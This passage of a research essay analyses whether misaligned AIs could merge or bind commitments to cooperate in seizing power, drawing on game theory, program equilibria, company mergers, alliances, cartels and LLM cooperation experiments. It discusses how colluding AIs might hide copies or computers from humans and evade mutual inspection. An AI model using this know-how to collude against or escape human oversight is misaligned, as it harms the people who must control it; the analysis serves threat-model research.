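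The shift in weights can be large. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gave a 60% probability to each thing that happened while B gave it 50%. After 20 such events, A's weight is 38 times B's, so the merged agent works almost entirely for A. Both could accept these terms beforehand, because each expected its own predictions to be better. But once B has lost most of its influence, it will regret the merger and have a reason to undo it if it still can.

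Critch assumes that A and B know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, an AI would often change its mind if it found that an equally capable partner disagreed, so the two would have less to bet on. It might also trade some of its weight for its partner's knowledge, and Critch leaves the terms of such a trade as an open problem.

Dai's original message proposed averaging the parties' beliefs as well as their goals. This falls short in the cake example, because the averaged belief gives red and green an even chance, so the robot splits the cake and each party gets 20. In a later reply to Critch's result, Dai wrote that AIs capable of merging would use decision procedures that survive a merger, so that two agents using the procedure could combine into one that still used it. He suspected that updateless decision theory might already have this property, though he had not thought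 about it much. An agent that follows this theory sticks to the plan that looked best before it saw any evidence.

This seems partly right. Suppose the robot chooses its whole plan before it sees the cake, picking the plan with the highest total when Alice's expected gain by her beliefs is added to Bob's by his. The bet scores 54 and splitting the cake scores 40, so the robot chooses the bet without changing its weights. But whoever guesses the wrong colour still gets nothing and has the same reason to regret the deal.

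### Do most company mergers fail?

Nobody has observed two AIs merging, but companies merge thousands of times a year. Writers on business often say that most mergers fail. Christensen, Alton and colleagues put the failure rate between 70% and 90%, citing "study after study" without naming any in that sentence.

Several of the best-known figures for how often mergers fail come from consultancies, and Aberger, who writes for a website about merging companies, lists four. KPMG found that 83% of 700 mergers failed to create value for shareholders. It apparently counted deals that made no difference as failures, since only 53% destroyed value. McKinsey found that 61% of acquisition programmes didn't earn back the cost of the money invested in them. Mercer found that 57% of 300 merged companies gave shareholders lower returns than their industry's average, but about half of all companies would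 do so without merging. A.T. Kearney found that 58% of 115 very large deals reduced shareholder value. With so few deals, the true share could be anywhere from about half to two-thirds. Only KPMG's figure is above 70%, and none reaches 90%.

Academic studies use larger samples. Lev and Gu (2024), in *We analyzed 40,000 M&A deals over 40 years. Here’s why 70-75% fail*, report that most of the acquisitions they studied missed their stated aims, and that the failure rate has risen. According to Enterprising Investor's *Book Review* (2024), Lev and Gu judged each deal by later sales and profit margins, the share price, and whether the buyer wrote off part of the price as a loss. A merger that does some good can fail such a test if its promoters promised more. The review contrasts their result with a 36% failure rate for companies' internal projects, but that number comes from a firm that sells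 project management software and may be based on a quite different definition of failure.

*The Merger Mystery* (Meeks and Meeks, 2022) summarises several dozen studies from ten countries. Only a fifth of these found that the average deal, or most deals, raised the combined firms' profits or made the buyer's shareholders richer. In one of the largest, which covered 4,450 American acquisitions between 2002 and 2017, buyers did 5.3% worse over two years than similar companies that bought nothing. An older American study, which tracked acquired businesses in their new owners' accounts, found that buyers later sold off a third of them.

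Much of this evidence concerns buyers. In Chicago Booth's *Forget What You’ve Read*, the economist Steven Kaplan argues that looking at buyers gives the wrong answer about whether mergers create value. Suppose two companies are worth $10 billion each, and merging them would save $2 billion. If one buys the other for $15 billion, the buyer's value falls to $7 billion, but the seller's shareholders get $15 billion, so the combined value rises from $20 billion to $22 billion. Kaplan reports that the combined value of buyer and seller usually rises when companies announce a merger.

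That rise reflects investors' expectations, which can be wrong. *Failure and success in mergers and acquisitions* (Renneboog and Vansteenkiste, 2019), a review of the academic literature, found that early gains often don't last. An analysis of 93 studies, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Hard Facts*, found that mergers on average began to harm shareholder value within a month of the announcement and continued to do so. Meeks and Meeks cite a study of a four-year wave of American deals in which buyers lost $134 billion more than sellers gained. Kaplan accepts that the very largest deals tend to go badly and says the most successful deals often add 10–20% to the buyer's size. A merger between two AIs of similar power would be more like the largest deals, which counts slightly against it.

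Bain was one source of the 70% failure rate, but *A Better Approach to Mergers and Acquisitions* (Harvard Business Review, 2024) reports that Bain now finds that close to 70% of mergers succeed. Bain credits practice, more careful checks before buying and better integration afterwards, though it also earns money by advising on mergers. Lev and Gu found the opposite trend over a period that includes Bain's, so the two must be using different tests of success. It seems fairly safe to say that buyers do badly on average, but it is much less certain that the typical merger leaves the two companies worse off together.

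The reasons mergers fail matter more here than the failure rate. Lev and Gu point out that many chief executives receive a large bonus for completing an acquisition, whether or not it works. Those who buy many companies also keep their jobs four or five years longer than those who buy few. These are agency costs, which Dai expects AIs to avoid. Overpaying, by contrast, reflects what the buyer did not know about the seller. An AI that accepted too little weight for its values in a merger would be making the same mistake.

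### When everyone wants the same thing

Mergers can also go wrong when nobody involved has a hidden aim. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer created two-person firms in a laboratory, with one student as manager and another as employee. Both had the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round the experimenter picked eight in a certain order, and the manager described them until the employee had chosen the same eight in the same order. The two earned the same amount, and earned more the faster they finished, so neither could gain by misleading the other.

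The average time per round fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth, because the pairs invented short names for the pictures. One pair started with a long description of three people looking at charts on two computers and ended up saying "PowerPoint". Another pair named a picture after a professor who looked like someone in it.

The experimenters then merged pairs of firms, so that one manager had to direct both his original employee and an employee from the other firm. The average time jumped from 48 to 130 seconds. In all 11 sessions, the five rounds after the merger were slower than the five before it. By the last five rounds the average was 61 seconds, compared with 52 for the separate firms. Five groups that had three members from the beginning worked as fast as the original pairs, so the delay came from the clash of names, not the extra person. The merged firm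 needed three people where the two firms had needed four, and if that saving is counted, it caught up in the sixth round.

The students underestimated how long the merged firm would take. Before the merger, they could win money by predicting its average time, and they had the full record of both firms' times. They predicted 69 seconds on average, but the actual average was 86. Just before the merger, the employees who were about to join the other firm rated their old manager's competence at 6.7 out of 9. At the end of the experiment, they rated their new manager's competence at 4.8.

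These results bear on a disagreement about how much shared values would help AIs run large companies. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that copies of a single AI would share the same values, so each could ask another for information and expect an honest answer. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that when he worked in large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand, not that his aims differed from the company's. He added that workers who agreed on everything would still have to explain such a plan to one another. Dai answered that the divisions of a merged firm could run almost as separate companies, with someone at the top looking for the few chances to gain by coordinating them.

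Shah came to think that conflicting aims are the bigger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai couldn't find where Hanson explained why. One possible explanation comes from Weber and Camerer's students, who had matching interests but still lost time because they used different names for the same picture. Most of that loss was gone after ten rounds, and AIs that can exchange data quickly might recover sooner. It seems to be a one-time loss when AIs merge.

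### Unions of states

States that merge give up some of the means of breaking their agreement. England and Scotland had shared a monarch since 1603 but kept separate parliaments until a single British parliament replaced them in 1707. England wanted to ensure that Scotland would not choose a different monarch, and Scotland wanted free access to English trade. The treaty in effect set how much weight each country had in the new state. Scotland had about a sixth of the people and got 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons, but it paid only about £1 in land tax for every £40 that England paid. England also gave Scotland nearly £400,000, partly because Scottish taxpayers would now help to repay English debts. Scotland kept its own laws and courts, and a separate act protected its Presbyterian church.

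No outside power guaranteed these promises, and the new parliament soon stretched them. In 1712 it restored the right of landowners to choose the ministers of Scottish churches. When it extended the malt tax to Scotland in 1713, a motion by Scottish lords to end the union failed by only four votes. Rebels seeking to restore the Stuart dynasty rose in 1715 and 1745. The union survived. Scotland's small army had become part of Britain's, so discontented Scottish politicians had no troops of their own, and trade with England and its colonies eventually made many Scots richer. In a 2014 referendum, 55% of Scottish voters chose to stay.

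The union of Egypt and Syria lasted less than four years. Syrian officers and politicians, who feared a communist takeover and distrusted one another, asked for it in early 1958. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, insisted on a full merger under his own rule, and Syria's political parties had to dissolve. Leaders of the Ba'ath party, who had expected to share power, resigned from the government at the end of 1959. Egyptians took many senior posts in Syria. In July 1961 Nasser nationalised banks and large companies, which hurt Syrian businessmen. That September, Syrian officers seized Damascus and sent Nasser's deputy back to Cairo, and Nasser decided not to fight to keep Syria.

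Most of the soldiers in Syria were still Syrian, so officers who wanted to leave the union had the means to do it. Scotland's politicians had no such force after 1707. Two cases can't show that this difference was decisive, and Scotland and England also shared a border, a monarch and a main language, while Egypt and Syria had no common border. But in both unions the smaller partner had to rely on the larger one's goodwill, because the partners had merged their governments but still had separate goals. Syrians had little reason to expect that Nasser would give their interests as much weight as Egypt's.

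### What carries over to AIs

If Dai's method worked, the merged AI would not favour A over B as Nasser's government favoured Egypt, because the agreed weights would be part of its goal. Company executives who chase bonuses and states that neglect a junior partner are therefore poor evidence against merging AIs. The Syrian officers are a closer parallel, because an AI could also break away if it kept back computers, money or a hidden copy of itself that still had its old goal, so A and B would have to check that neither had held anything back.

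Dai's argument also depends on A and B being able to build an AI that pursues exactly the goal they agreed on. People can't yet do this reliably, which is why they worry about misaligned AIs. If A and B can't either, they will have handed everything they own to an agent with different goals. This agency cost is worse than any a company faces, because shareholders can at least dismiss a manager.

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and their goals, as far as they have any, are spread across billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. When critics raised this, Dai answered that AIs could merge their goals without writing them down, by finding the parts of their networks that encode the goals and optimising for a weighted average of those parts' outputs, though they would probably have to look inside the networks to settle the weights in that average. He also expected AIs whose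 goals were easy to separate to outcompete those whose goals were mixed in with the rest of the network.

Researchers can't yet reliably find the part of a large network that holds its goals, and there may be no such part. They can average the weights of two models that started as copies of the same model, and the result often keeps some of the skills of both. But averaging blends everything in the two models at once, so it can't combine their goals in chosen proportions.

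A and B could use a cruder method that doesn't require them to know where in their own networks their goals are. Each could score many possible outcomes, and they could train a new network on the weighted average of their scores. But each would have a reason to exaggerate its scores. The new network might also behave differently in situations unlike those in its training, including a victory over humans.

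## AIs that inspect each other or prove their commitments

To merge, A and B have to give everything they own to a new agent. They could instead keep their separate goals and make their agreement binding. Each could read the other's decision rule before acting, or limit its own future actions in a way the other can check. People can limit their future actions a little with deposits and contracts, but they can't read each other's minds.

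### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B each write a program to choose between loyalty and betrayal on their behalf, and each program can read the other before it chooses. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this situation in 2004 and called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The best-known example is a program that keeps the agreement if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1984 paper. If both allies submit this program, each gets 60. If B submits anything else, A's program betrays it, and B gets 30 at most. B therefore has no reason to switch, even if the allies will never deal with each other again and no court will enforce their agreement.

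This is a conditional commitment, a rule of the form "I cooperate if your decision rule makes you cooperate". If A had made only an ordinary promise, B could still get 90 by betraying A, but here B can't, because A's program cooperates only with a program that will cooperate in return.

The method does not determine which terms the players agree on. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's result that programs can support any payoffs the players could reach in the original game, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself. For A and B that minimum is 30. A could therefore submit a program that is loyal 60% of the time if B submits a particular program that is always loyal to it, and that betrays otherwise. A would then get 72 on average and B 36, and B would accept because any other program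 would get it at most 30. But if B has submitted an equally greedy program, both betray, much like Schelling's house buyer and seller who have each ruled out the other's price. Two programs that always betray are also an equilibrium, so the allies still have to agree on what to submit.

### Programs that tolerate differences

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a trivial change to one copy, such as an added comment, is enough to make it betray the other. AIs from different developers would almost never submit identical code unless they had arranged it beforehand, and members of a coalition would have to update all their copies at once.

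A sturdier program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Its decision then depends on what the other program does rather than how it is written. When two such programs meet, both searches succeed, even though each program's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Roughly, the theorem says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement. "Both programs cooperate" is such a statement, because if a proof of it existed, both programs would find it and cooperate. Critch showed that the argument also works for programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough.

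A cautious program like this is never loyal to a partner that betrays it, because it is loyal only when it has proved that its partner will be loyal. A more trusting program, which is loyal unless it can prove that its partner will betray it, does worse. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the two meet, the cautious program betrays and the trusting one stays loyal. With the payoffs of A and B, the cautious program would get 90 and the trusting one 0. Each program's rule is the other's with loyalty and betrayal swapped, so they must make opposite choices, and the cautious one can't be the one that is betrayed.

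It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that only has to run its partner's program. With a small probability, say 5%, it keeps the agreement unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates how its partner's program would treat it and does the same. If both allies submit this program, A's program usually simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on, until one keeps the agreement unconditionally and the rest copy it. Both allies then get 60, after an average of 19 simulations. If B instead submits a program that always betrays, A's program betrays it 95% of the time, and B gets 33 on average. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that this program and the proof-seeking one also cooperate with each other, so allies could use either without agreeing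 on which.

Simulation is harder to use in larger coalitions. With three members, each program has two others to simulate, so every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average and the calculation may never end. A program that simulates only one partner, chosen at random, may be unable to tell whom to punish, since a partner that betrays in the simulation may itself be punishing the third. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which fix in advance how many layers of simulation to run. With these shared numbers, simulation can support nearly every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can. Cooper and colleagues also proved that simulation can't support all of those outcomes without shared random numbers, so a large coalition might need a random source that every member trusts.

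### How much A has to see

So far, each program has read all of the other. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that see only part of their partner, such as its answers to some test questions. They proved that if each player can always change what its program does without changing what its partner observes, inspection makes no difference, and A and B betray each other as before. Even if A knows a lot about B, that doesn't help if a program that would betray A looks the same to A as one that wouldn't.

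Inspection doesn't have to be perfect to deter betrayal, though. Suppose A detects a planned betrayal with probability *d* and then betrays B too. If B plans a betrayal, it can expect 90(1 − *d*) + 30*d*, which is less than the 60 it would get from loyalty if *d* is more than 0.5. If A also wrongly accuses a loyal partner 20% of the time, and the allies then call off the alliance and get 30 each, *d* has to be more than 0.6. If A makes no false accusations but the opponent adds 50 to the reward for betraying a loyal partner, *d* has to be more than about 0.73.

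Duclaux and colleagues found a similar threshold in simulations of eight simple programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, by how much of a program's uncertainty about its partner's identity a signal removed. When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of a suitable partner, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual betrayal. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread became fully cooperative. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The figures depend on the eight programs chosen, and partly on an unsolved question in logic. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer to that question, high transparency still brought full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

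### Readable designs, arbiters and go-betweens

The mathematics doesn't explain how real AIs would come to understand each other. Leskelä's survey of commitment methods includes three ways they might.

One approach is to build AIs with mutually transparent designs. Each AI's goals and reasoning would need a form compact enough for the others to follow, which could make the AI less capable. Leskelä mentions an argument that this loss of capability may be small, because many different models often do equally well at the same prediction task, so some of them are probably easy to understand. She doubts that this extends to general intelligence, especially where AIs compete and have to use computing power efficiently. An AI made of separate modules might be easier to check piece by piece, but it could use trustworthy modules for a treacherous purpose.

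AIs that can't read each other could pool their resources to build an arbiter, a much more capable system that judges whether each of them intends to keep a commitment. The arbiter doesn't have to punish anyone, so agents that would refuse a ruler might accept it. If they build it together, each can be fairly confident that none of the others has secretly biased it. But the arbiter needs far more computing power than its clients, and its needs increase as they grow. For A and B, it is worth at most 60 in total, because loyalty gains each of them an extra 30. Leskelä suggests that AIs might need an arbiter only until they have made their most important bargains, which would limit the total computing power it uses.

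An arbiter may not be able to fully understand an AI even if the arbiter is far more capable. Leskelä points out that researchers still can't explain most of the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons after years of trying. An arbiter would therefore have to rely partly on an AI's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. Misaligned AIs would also have to hide the arbiter's computers from humans. To build the arbiter, they would have to know how to give a new AI exactly the goals they intended, as they would in a merger.

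Using a go-between, an AI that vouches for others, takes fewer resources. Leskelä imagines networks in which AIs sell one another their judgements of other agents. But doubt accumulates along a chain of go-betweens. If an AI needs to be more than 50% sure of its partner, the chain can have at most six links when each is 90% reliable, and at most three when each is 80% reliable.

The go-between may also want a share of the gains. Leskelä mentions the Myerson value, a formula for dividing a group's gains that rewards members who connect others. Suppose A and C can each raise their payoff from 30 to 60, but only if B vouches for them. The formula splits the extra 60 equally among the three, so B gets 20 and A and C end up with 50 each. In a conspiracy, B would also know enough to betray both of them. Which AIs trust each other at the start depends largely on accidents of design and history,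 so some plotters might find no chain of trust linking them.

All three methods seem to suit cooperation better than extortion. An AI may need its victim to examine it before its threat is credible, and Leskelä notes that the victim can refuse.

### Deposits and contracts run by software

A and B might not need to understand each other if each could limit what it is able to do. A verifiable commitment restricts future actions in a way that others can check and nobody can undo.

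Escrow is a familiar version. Each ally deposits 40 with a third party, who returns it only if that ally keeps the agreement, so the deposit works like a fine of 40. A traitor never holds its partner's deposit, whereas it would hold its partner's gold if the allies had exchanged gold as hostages. But the allies have to trust the third party, who could steal all 80 or take a bribe from the traitor.

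Software can replace the holder. A smart contract is a program that many computers run together on a blockchain, a shared record that no single operator controls. A and B can read the contract's rules before they deposit anything, and neither can change them afterwards unless its code allows it. A smart contract can also exchange two digital assets so that either both change hands or neither does, which prevents one party from taking the other's asset without giving up its own.

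Attackers have targeted these contracts. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the operators who order transactions can see other people's commitments and profit by acting just before or after them. An agent might also flood the network so that its rival's commitments never arrive. The paper cites incidents in which attackers exploited the terms of such commitments and caused a loss of $20 million. Even without an attack, the deals can be lopsided. In some experiments with learning agents, the agent that proposed the contract took nearly all the gains.

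A software contract also can't verify whether the information it receives is true. If A and B agree to attack at dawn, somebody has to report whether B attacked, and that person could take a bribe as easily as a judge could. Software contracts therefore work best for things that exist as digital records, such as currency or the keys to encrypted files. They can't control what B does with a robot or a factory, or stop B from revealing a secret it has already learned.

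The deposits may also be too small. If the allies plan to seize power and the stakes are 100 times larger, each would have to deposit more than 3,000 before the plot began, and few plotters own that much at that point. A currency that runs on human-owned computers might also be worthless after the takeover.

Cryptography lets B prove that a particular neural network produced a particular answer without revealing the network. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that producing the proof took 10 to 20 times as long as running the network alone, for networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They expected large improvements. Such a proof could assure A that B is still running the network A inspected, but not that the network is loyal.

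Physical devices can also carry out some commitments automatically. Leskelä gives the example of Soviet systems for retaliating after a nuclear attack with minimal human involvement, which sensors alone could apparently trigger. A rival can understand a simple device more easily than a mind. But simple devices are rigid, and nuclear warning systems have nearly caused launches because of unusual weather. Simple devices also can't represent the details of a complicated trade.

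To bind each other's conduct more generally, A and B could build a joint enforcer, a system strong enough to punish either of them. It would need to stay stronger than each ally after the victory, when one of them might be growing quickly. The allies could reduce the risk of building it by handing over weapons and computers in small steps. If the enforcer's only goal were to uphold the agreement, it would have no use for a bribe, whereas a human judge might. But if the allies got its goal wrong, they would have armed a third rival.

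### What an inspector can miss

To inspect today's AIs, A would have to rely on interpretability research, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Researchers can identify some of the concepts a large network uses, but they can't yet certify what it is aiming at, let alone that it will stay loyal when betrayal would bring it power. Duclaux and colleagues expect interpretability tools to help AIs reason about one another, but they say much work remains to get from their toy programs to large networks.

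AIs could partly get round this. Copies of one network can recognise each other without understanding how they work, although their instructions may differ. A could also simulate B without understanding how B works, but it would need a copy of B's network to run. B might not want to hand one over, since A could search it for weaknesses. The simulated B must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about testing, which can deter treachery only if an agent can't tell a test from the real situation. A convincing simulation of a victory over humans would be hard to build.

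Leskelä raises a problem that would remain even if A could read B perfectly. Before the inspection, B could start a separate program that will seize A's computers after the victory, then erase its own record of having done so. A would then find that B sincerely intended to be loyal. B could also hide a copy of itself, as it could before a merger. Leskelä thinks a rule against hiding anything relevant would be impossibly strict, because even small differences in what two agents know can turn out to matter.

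A hidden copy needs a computer to run on, so A could count the chips B controls and look for payments to outside suppliers. By the calculation above, B would not hide a copy if A were more than 50% likely to find it. Each ally could also train a new agent for this one deal while the other watched. The new agents would have had no earlier chance to hide anything. But the original AIs would still exist, along with whatever they had hidden, and Leskelä notes that a generally capable agent would probably still have to carry out the deal. The objection about hidden copies seems stronger than the one about opaque networks, because better tools for reading minds would not answer it.

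Unequal skill is also a problem. If B is much better at concealment than A is at detection, A may catch only 30% of B's plans to cheat, and B gains more by cheating. A can foresee this and refuse to join, so B also loses unless it can get A to trust it. An arbiter more capable than both could help. The allies could also act in turn, and Schelling noted that a conditional promise from one of them is then enough. B, the more skilled reader, would check that A's program contains the promise and then act first, so A would never have to understand B. This works only if A can see what B did and B has no later chance to cheat, but after a seizure of power B usually would have one.

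### What language models do with this information

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could predict a strategy's behavior from its code. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% with nearly all the names in the code scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance. The strategies were not written to fool a reader, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would detect deliberate deception.

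They also had copies of a Chinese model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other over ten stages. Before each new stage, each copy could read its opponent's previous program. Misleading programs were common only among copies told to deceive, which did not earn much more than their opponents. After the first stage, the programs relied much less on reading the opponent's code, since the copies could adapt to what they had already seen. The researchers then calculated which types of agent would spread if successful ones became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their score displaced both.

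Models also respond to enforcement. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs proportional to those of A and B. In single games without contracts or mediators, the recent models always defected. In one version, players could sign contracts that moved payoffs between them depending on what each did, much as court-ordered damages do. In another, they could let a mediator choose for them under a published rule. The rule could, for example, make the mediator cooperate only if every player had delegated. Contracts and mediators restored cooperation best. Repeated play worked much less well when partners changed. But the experimenters guaranteed that the contracts would be enforced and the mediator would be honest, which plotters would have to arrange for themselves.

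Models may also cooperate because they believe they are alike. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was to them, from 0% to 100%, before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of the rise in cooperation came before 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. Each condition had only ten answers, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

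Many of the models treated the score as the chance that their partner would choose as they did. Suppose A thinks B will make the same choice with probability *s* and will otherwise betray. A then expects 60*s* from loyalty and 30 from betrayal, so A stays loyal if *s* is above 0.5. This reasoning is controversial because A's choice doesn't cause B's, and A gets 30 more by betraying whatever B does. An AI that reasons this way could cooperate with its copies without inspecting them or binding itself. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that individual advantage doesn't fully explain how agents behaved in the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

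Cooperation of this kind is easy to exploit. Kundu and colleagues found that the Gemini and Claude models they tested responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and that models tended to rate one another as highly similar when making their own judgments. An AI that wanted to betray such a partner, or a human running a decoy, might only need to claim to be similar to it.

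## How many coalition failures are commitment problems

Better ways of making promises binding can save only the coalitions that would break up without them. They would not help plotters the police overheard, or a cartel whose customers found a cheaper supplier outside the cartel. To judge how much AIs could gain from binding themselves better than people do, we need to know what share of human coalitions failed because their members could not bind themselves. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, but researchers have counted how often states desert their allies and recorded how cartels end, and we can sort many of those failures by cause.

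### A rule for sorting failures

A simple test for a commitment problem is whether the coalition would have held if its original terms had been enforceable at no cost. If A and B agree to be loyal and B betrays A for 90, the failure counts as a commitment problem, because both would have kept an enforceable agreement and got 60 each. It does not count if the ruler's own spies discover the plot, or if A and B both fight loyally and lose.

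Costless enforcement means that every breach is detected, so under this rule a failure counts as a commitment problem even if it happened only because neither partner could see what the other was doing. This makes the share larger than it would be for a method that binds partners without letting them monitor each other. The rule also covers only terms the partners agreed on. If a cartel has fixed its prices for one year and can't agree on prices for the next, enforcing the old terms would not keep it together.

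People may also agree to terms only because nobody can enforce them. If Stalin's allies could have held him to the free elections he promised for Poland at Yalta, he would probably have refused to sign or demanded something in return. A breach should therefore count as a commitment problem only if the parties would still have made the deal knowing they would have to keep it. Otherwise, they had a conflict of interest that loose wording concealed.

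### Allies who stay out of the war

Military alliances usually have written terms, so researchers can check whether members kept them. Two studies from the 1980s measured how often states joined their allies' wars. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for Norway's defence research institute, gives the rates as 27% and 23%.

Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that many of the absent allies had never promised to fight. Treaties often apply only to a particular enemy or region, and some don't require members to fight at all. Storm gives the example of SEATO, an alliance for the defence of Southeast Asia. The United States had committed to act only against communist aggression, so the treaty did not oblige it to help Pakistan, another member, against India in 1971. Leeds and colleagues compared what states did with what their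 treaties required, using data up to the end of the Second World War, and found that states had honoured their commitments 74.5% of the time.

*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003 and found that states honoured 50% of their commitments. The rate fell sharply around 1945, most clearly for defence pacts, in which states promise to help a partner that is attacked. The figures Storm reports imply that states honoured 36 of 59 such commitments (61%) before 1945 but only 6 of 43 (14%) afterwards. States kept 41% of defence commitments over the whole period, so they must have kept more than half of their other promises, such as promises to stay neutral, which are easier to keep than promises to join a war.

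Storm doubts that states became so much less reliable. An alliance enters these data only if a member fights another state in a war with at least 500 battle deaths within a year. States signed far more defence pacts after 1945, but such wars tested only 19% of the pacts in force, compared with 53% in the earlier period. Enemies may have left the others alone because they expected the allies to fight. If so, the wars mostly tested alliances that already looked weak.

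The standard for honouring a commitment is also strict. A state has to lose at least 100 soldiers in battle or send at least 1,000 troops, so sending weapons or warships may not count. Storm identifies five US alliance commitments that a war tested between 1945 and 2003, and by this standard the United States broke all of them.

In 1958, mainland China shelled islands that Taiwan held. American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys and the islands did not fall, so this coalition did not fail. When an earlier crisis over the islands began in 1954, the United States and Taiwan did not yet have a defence treaty to enforce. Two more of the five commitments come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both, and could not have fought for either without fighting the other. The last commitment is to Pakistan in 1971, which had a separate 1959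 agreement with the United States. Enforcement might have changed what America did, depending on how one reads the agreement.

So at most one of the five seems to be a commitment problem. Most of America's two-country defence treaties require each party only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". Enforcing such a promise perfectly would change little, because almost any action would satisfy it. But America was unusually powerful and unusually careful about what it promised, so its record is a poor guide to other states.

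Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimate that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two centuries, a rate between the two main figures. They also find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with several members, but they trace the lower figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases. The drop after 1945 may therefore reflect a few conflicts more than a general decline in loyalty.

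### Why allies desert

Leaders don't usually sign alliances they expect to break, because alliances are burdensome. Leeds (2003) infers in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* that states break their promises either because something has changed since they signed or because they lose little by doing so. The data, from 1816 to 1944, fit this account. States were much more likely to desert an ally if their power or way of making policy had changed. Major powers and states that were not democracies, which Leeds expects to suffer less from breaking their word, also deserted more often. Nieman and Gibler disagree about democracy and argue that a state's strategic environment matters more.

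Most desertions of the kinds Leeds describes count as commitment problems. Both sides wanted the treaty when they signed it, but one later decided it was better off not honoring it. An enforceable treaty would have bound a state even if it had grown stronger or changed its government.

Some desertions would have happened even with an enforcer. In September 1914, Russia promised Britain and France not to make a separate peace with Germany. The Bolsheviks seized power in 1917 and made one in March 1918. An enforcer could have forbidden the peace, but the Russian army was disintegrating and had little left to contribute.

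As a rough estimate for alliances, suppose enforceable terms would have prevented three-quarters of the 23 defence commitments broken before 1945, when promises tended to be more specific, and a fifth of the 37 broken afterwards. Lack of commitment would account for about 41% of the 60 failures. If enforcement would have prevented half of the later breaches, the share would be about 60%. These fractions are guesses, and no study has coded all 60 cases by this rule.

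The alliance figures also leave out coalitions that failed even though everyone kept the treaty. Britain and France declared war on Germany in 1939, as they had promised Poland, but did little to help while Germany and the Soviet Union overran it. A researcher who checks only whether an ally went to war would record a success. The figures also miss desertions that happen without a war. France had a treaty to defend Czechoslovakia, but in 1938 it pressed the Czechs to give up their border regions, and no war followed to test the promise. *Previous commitments & future promises*, a conference paper on broken agreements, notes that states may violate a treaty without a war ever triggering its obligations.

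### How cartels end

Cartel records are better in one respect, because they include endings that no member caused. Levenstein and Suslow identified the main cause for 79 of their 81 international cartels. The last column of the table applies the coding rule to their categories.

| What ended the cartel | Cartels | Average life in years | Would enforceable terms have saved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investigation that grew out of another case | 13 | 8.8 | Sometimes |
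| A customer's complaint | 7 | 4.0 | No |
| An investigation from other sources, including whistleblowers | 29 | 8.2 | Rarely |
| A member's application for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 | Often |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 | Yes |
| Growth of producers outside the cartel | 7 | 6.4 | No |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 | Unclear |

The authorities had a part in 66 of the 79 cartel endings. Cheating was the main cause of only six, or 8%. One of these was the aluminium phosphide cartel, which collapsed after eleven months because a producer charged much less than the agreed price. Cheating itself was much more common, but many cartels put up with a little of it for years.

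If the 17 cases in which firms sought amnesty count as defections, the share rises to 29%, or 23 endings. Levenstein and Suslow argue that they should count, because a firm that has decided to leave a cartel has every reason to ask for amnesty at the same time. In the 13 cases that grew out of another investigation, firms already caught in one market often gave evidence about a second cartel to reduce their penalties. If all 13 also count as defections, the share is 46%.

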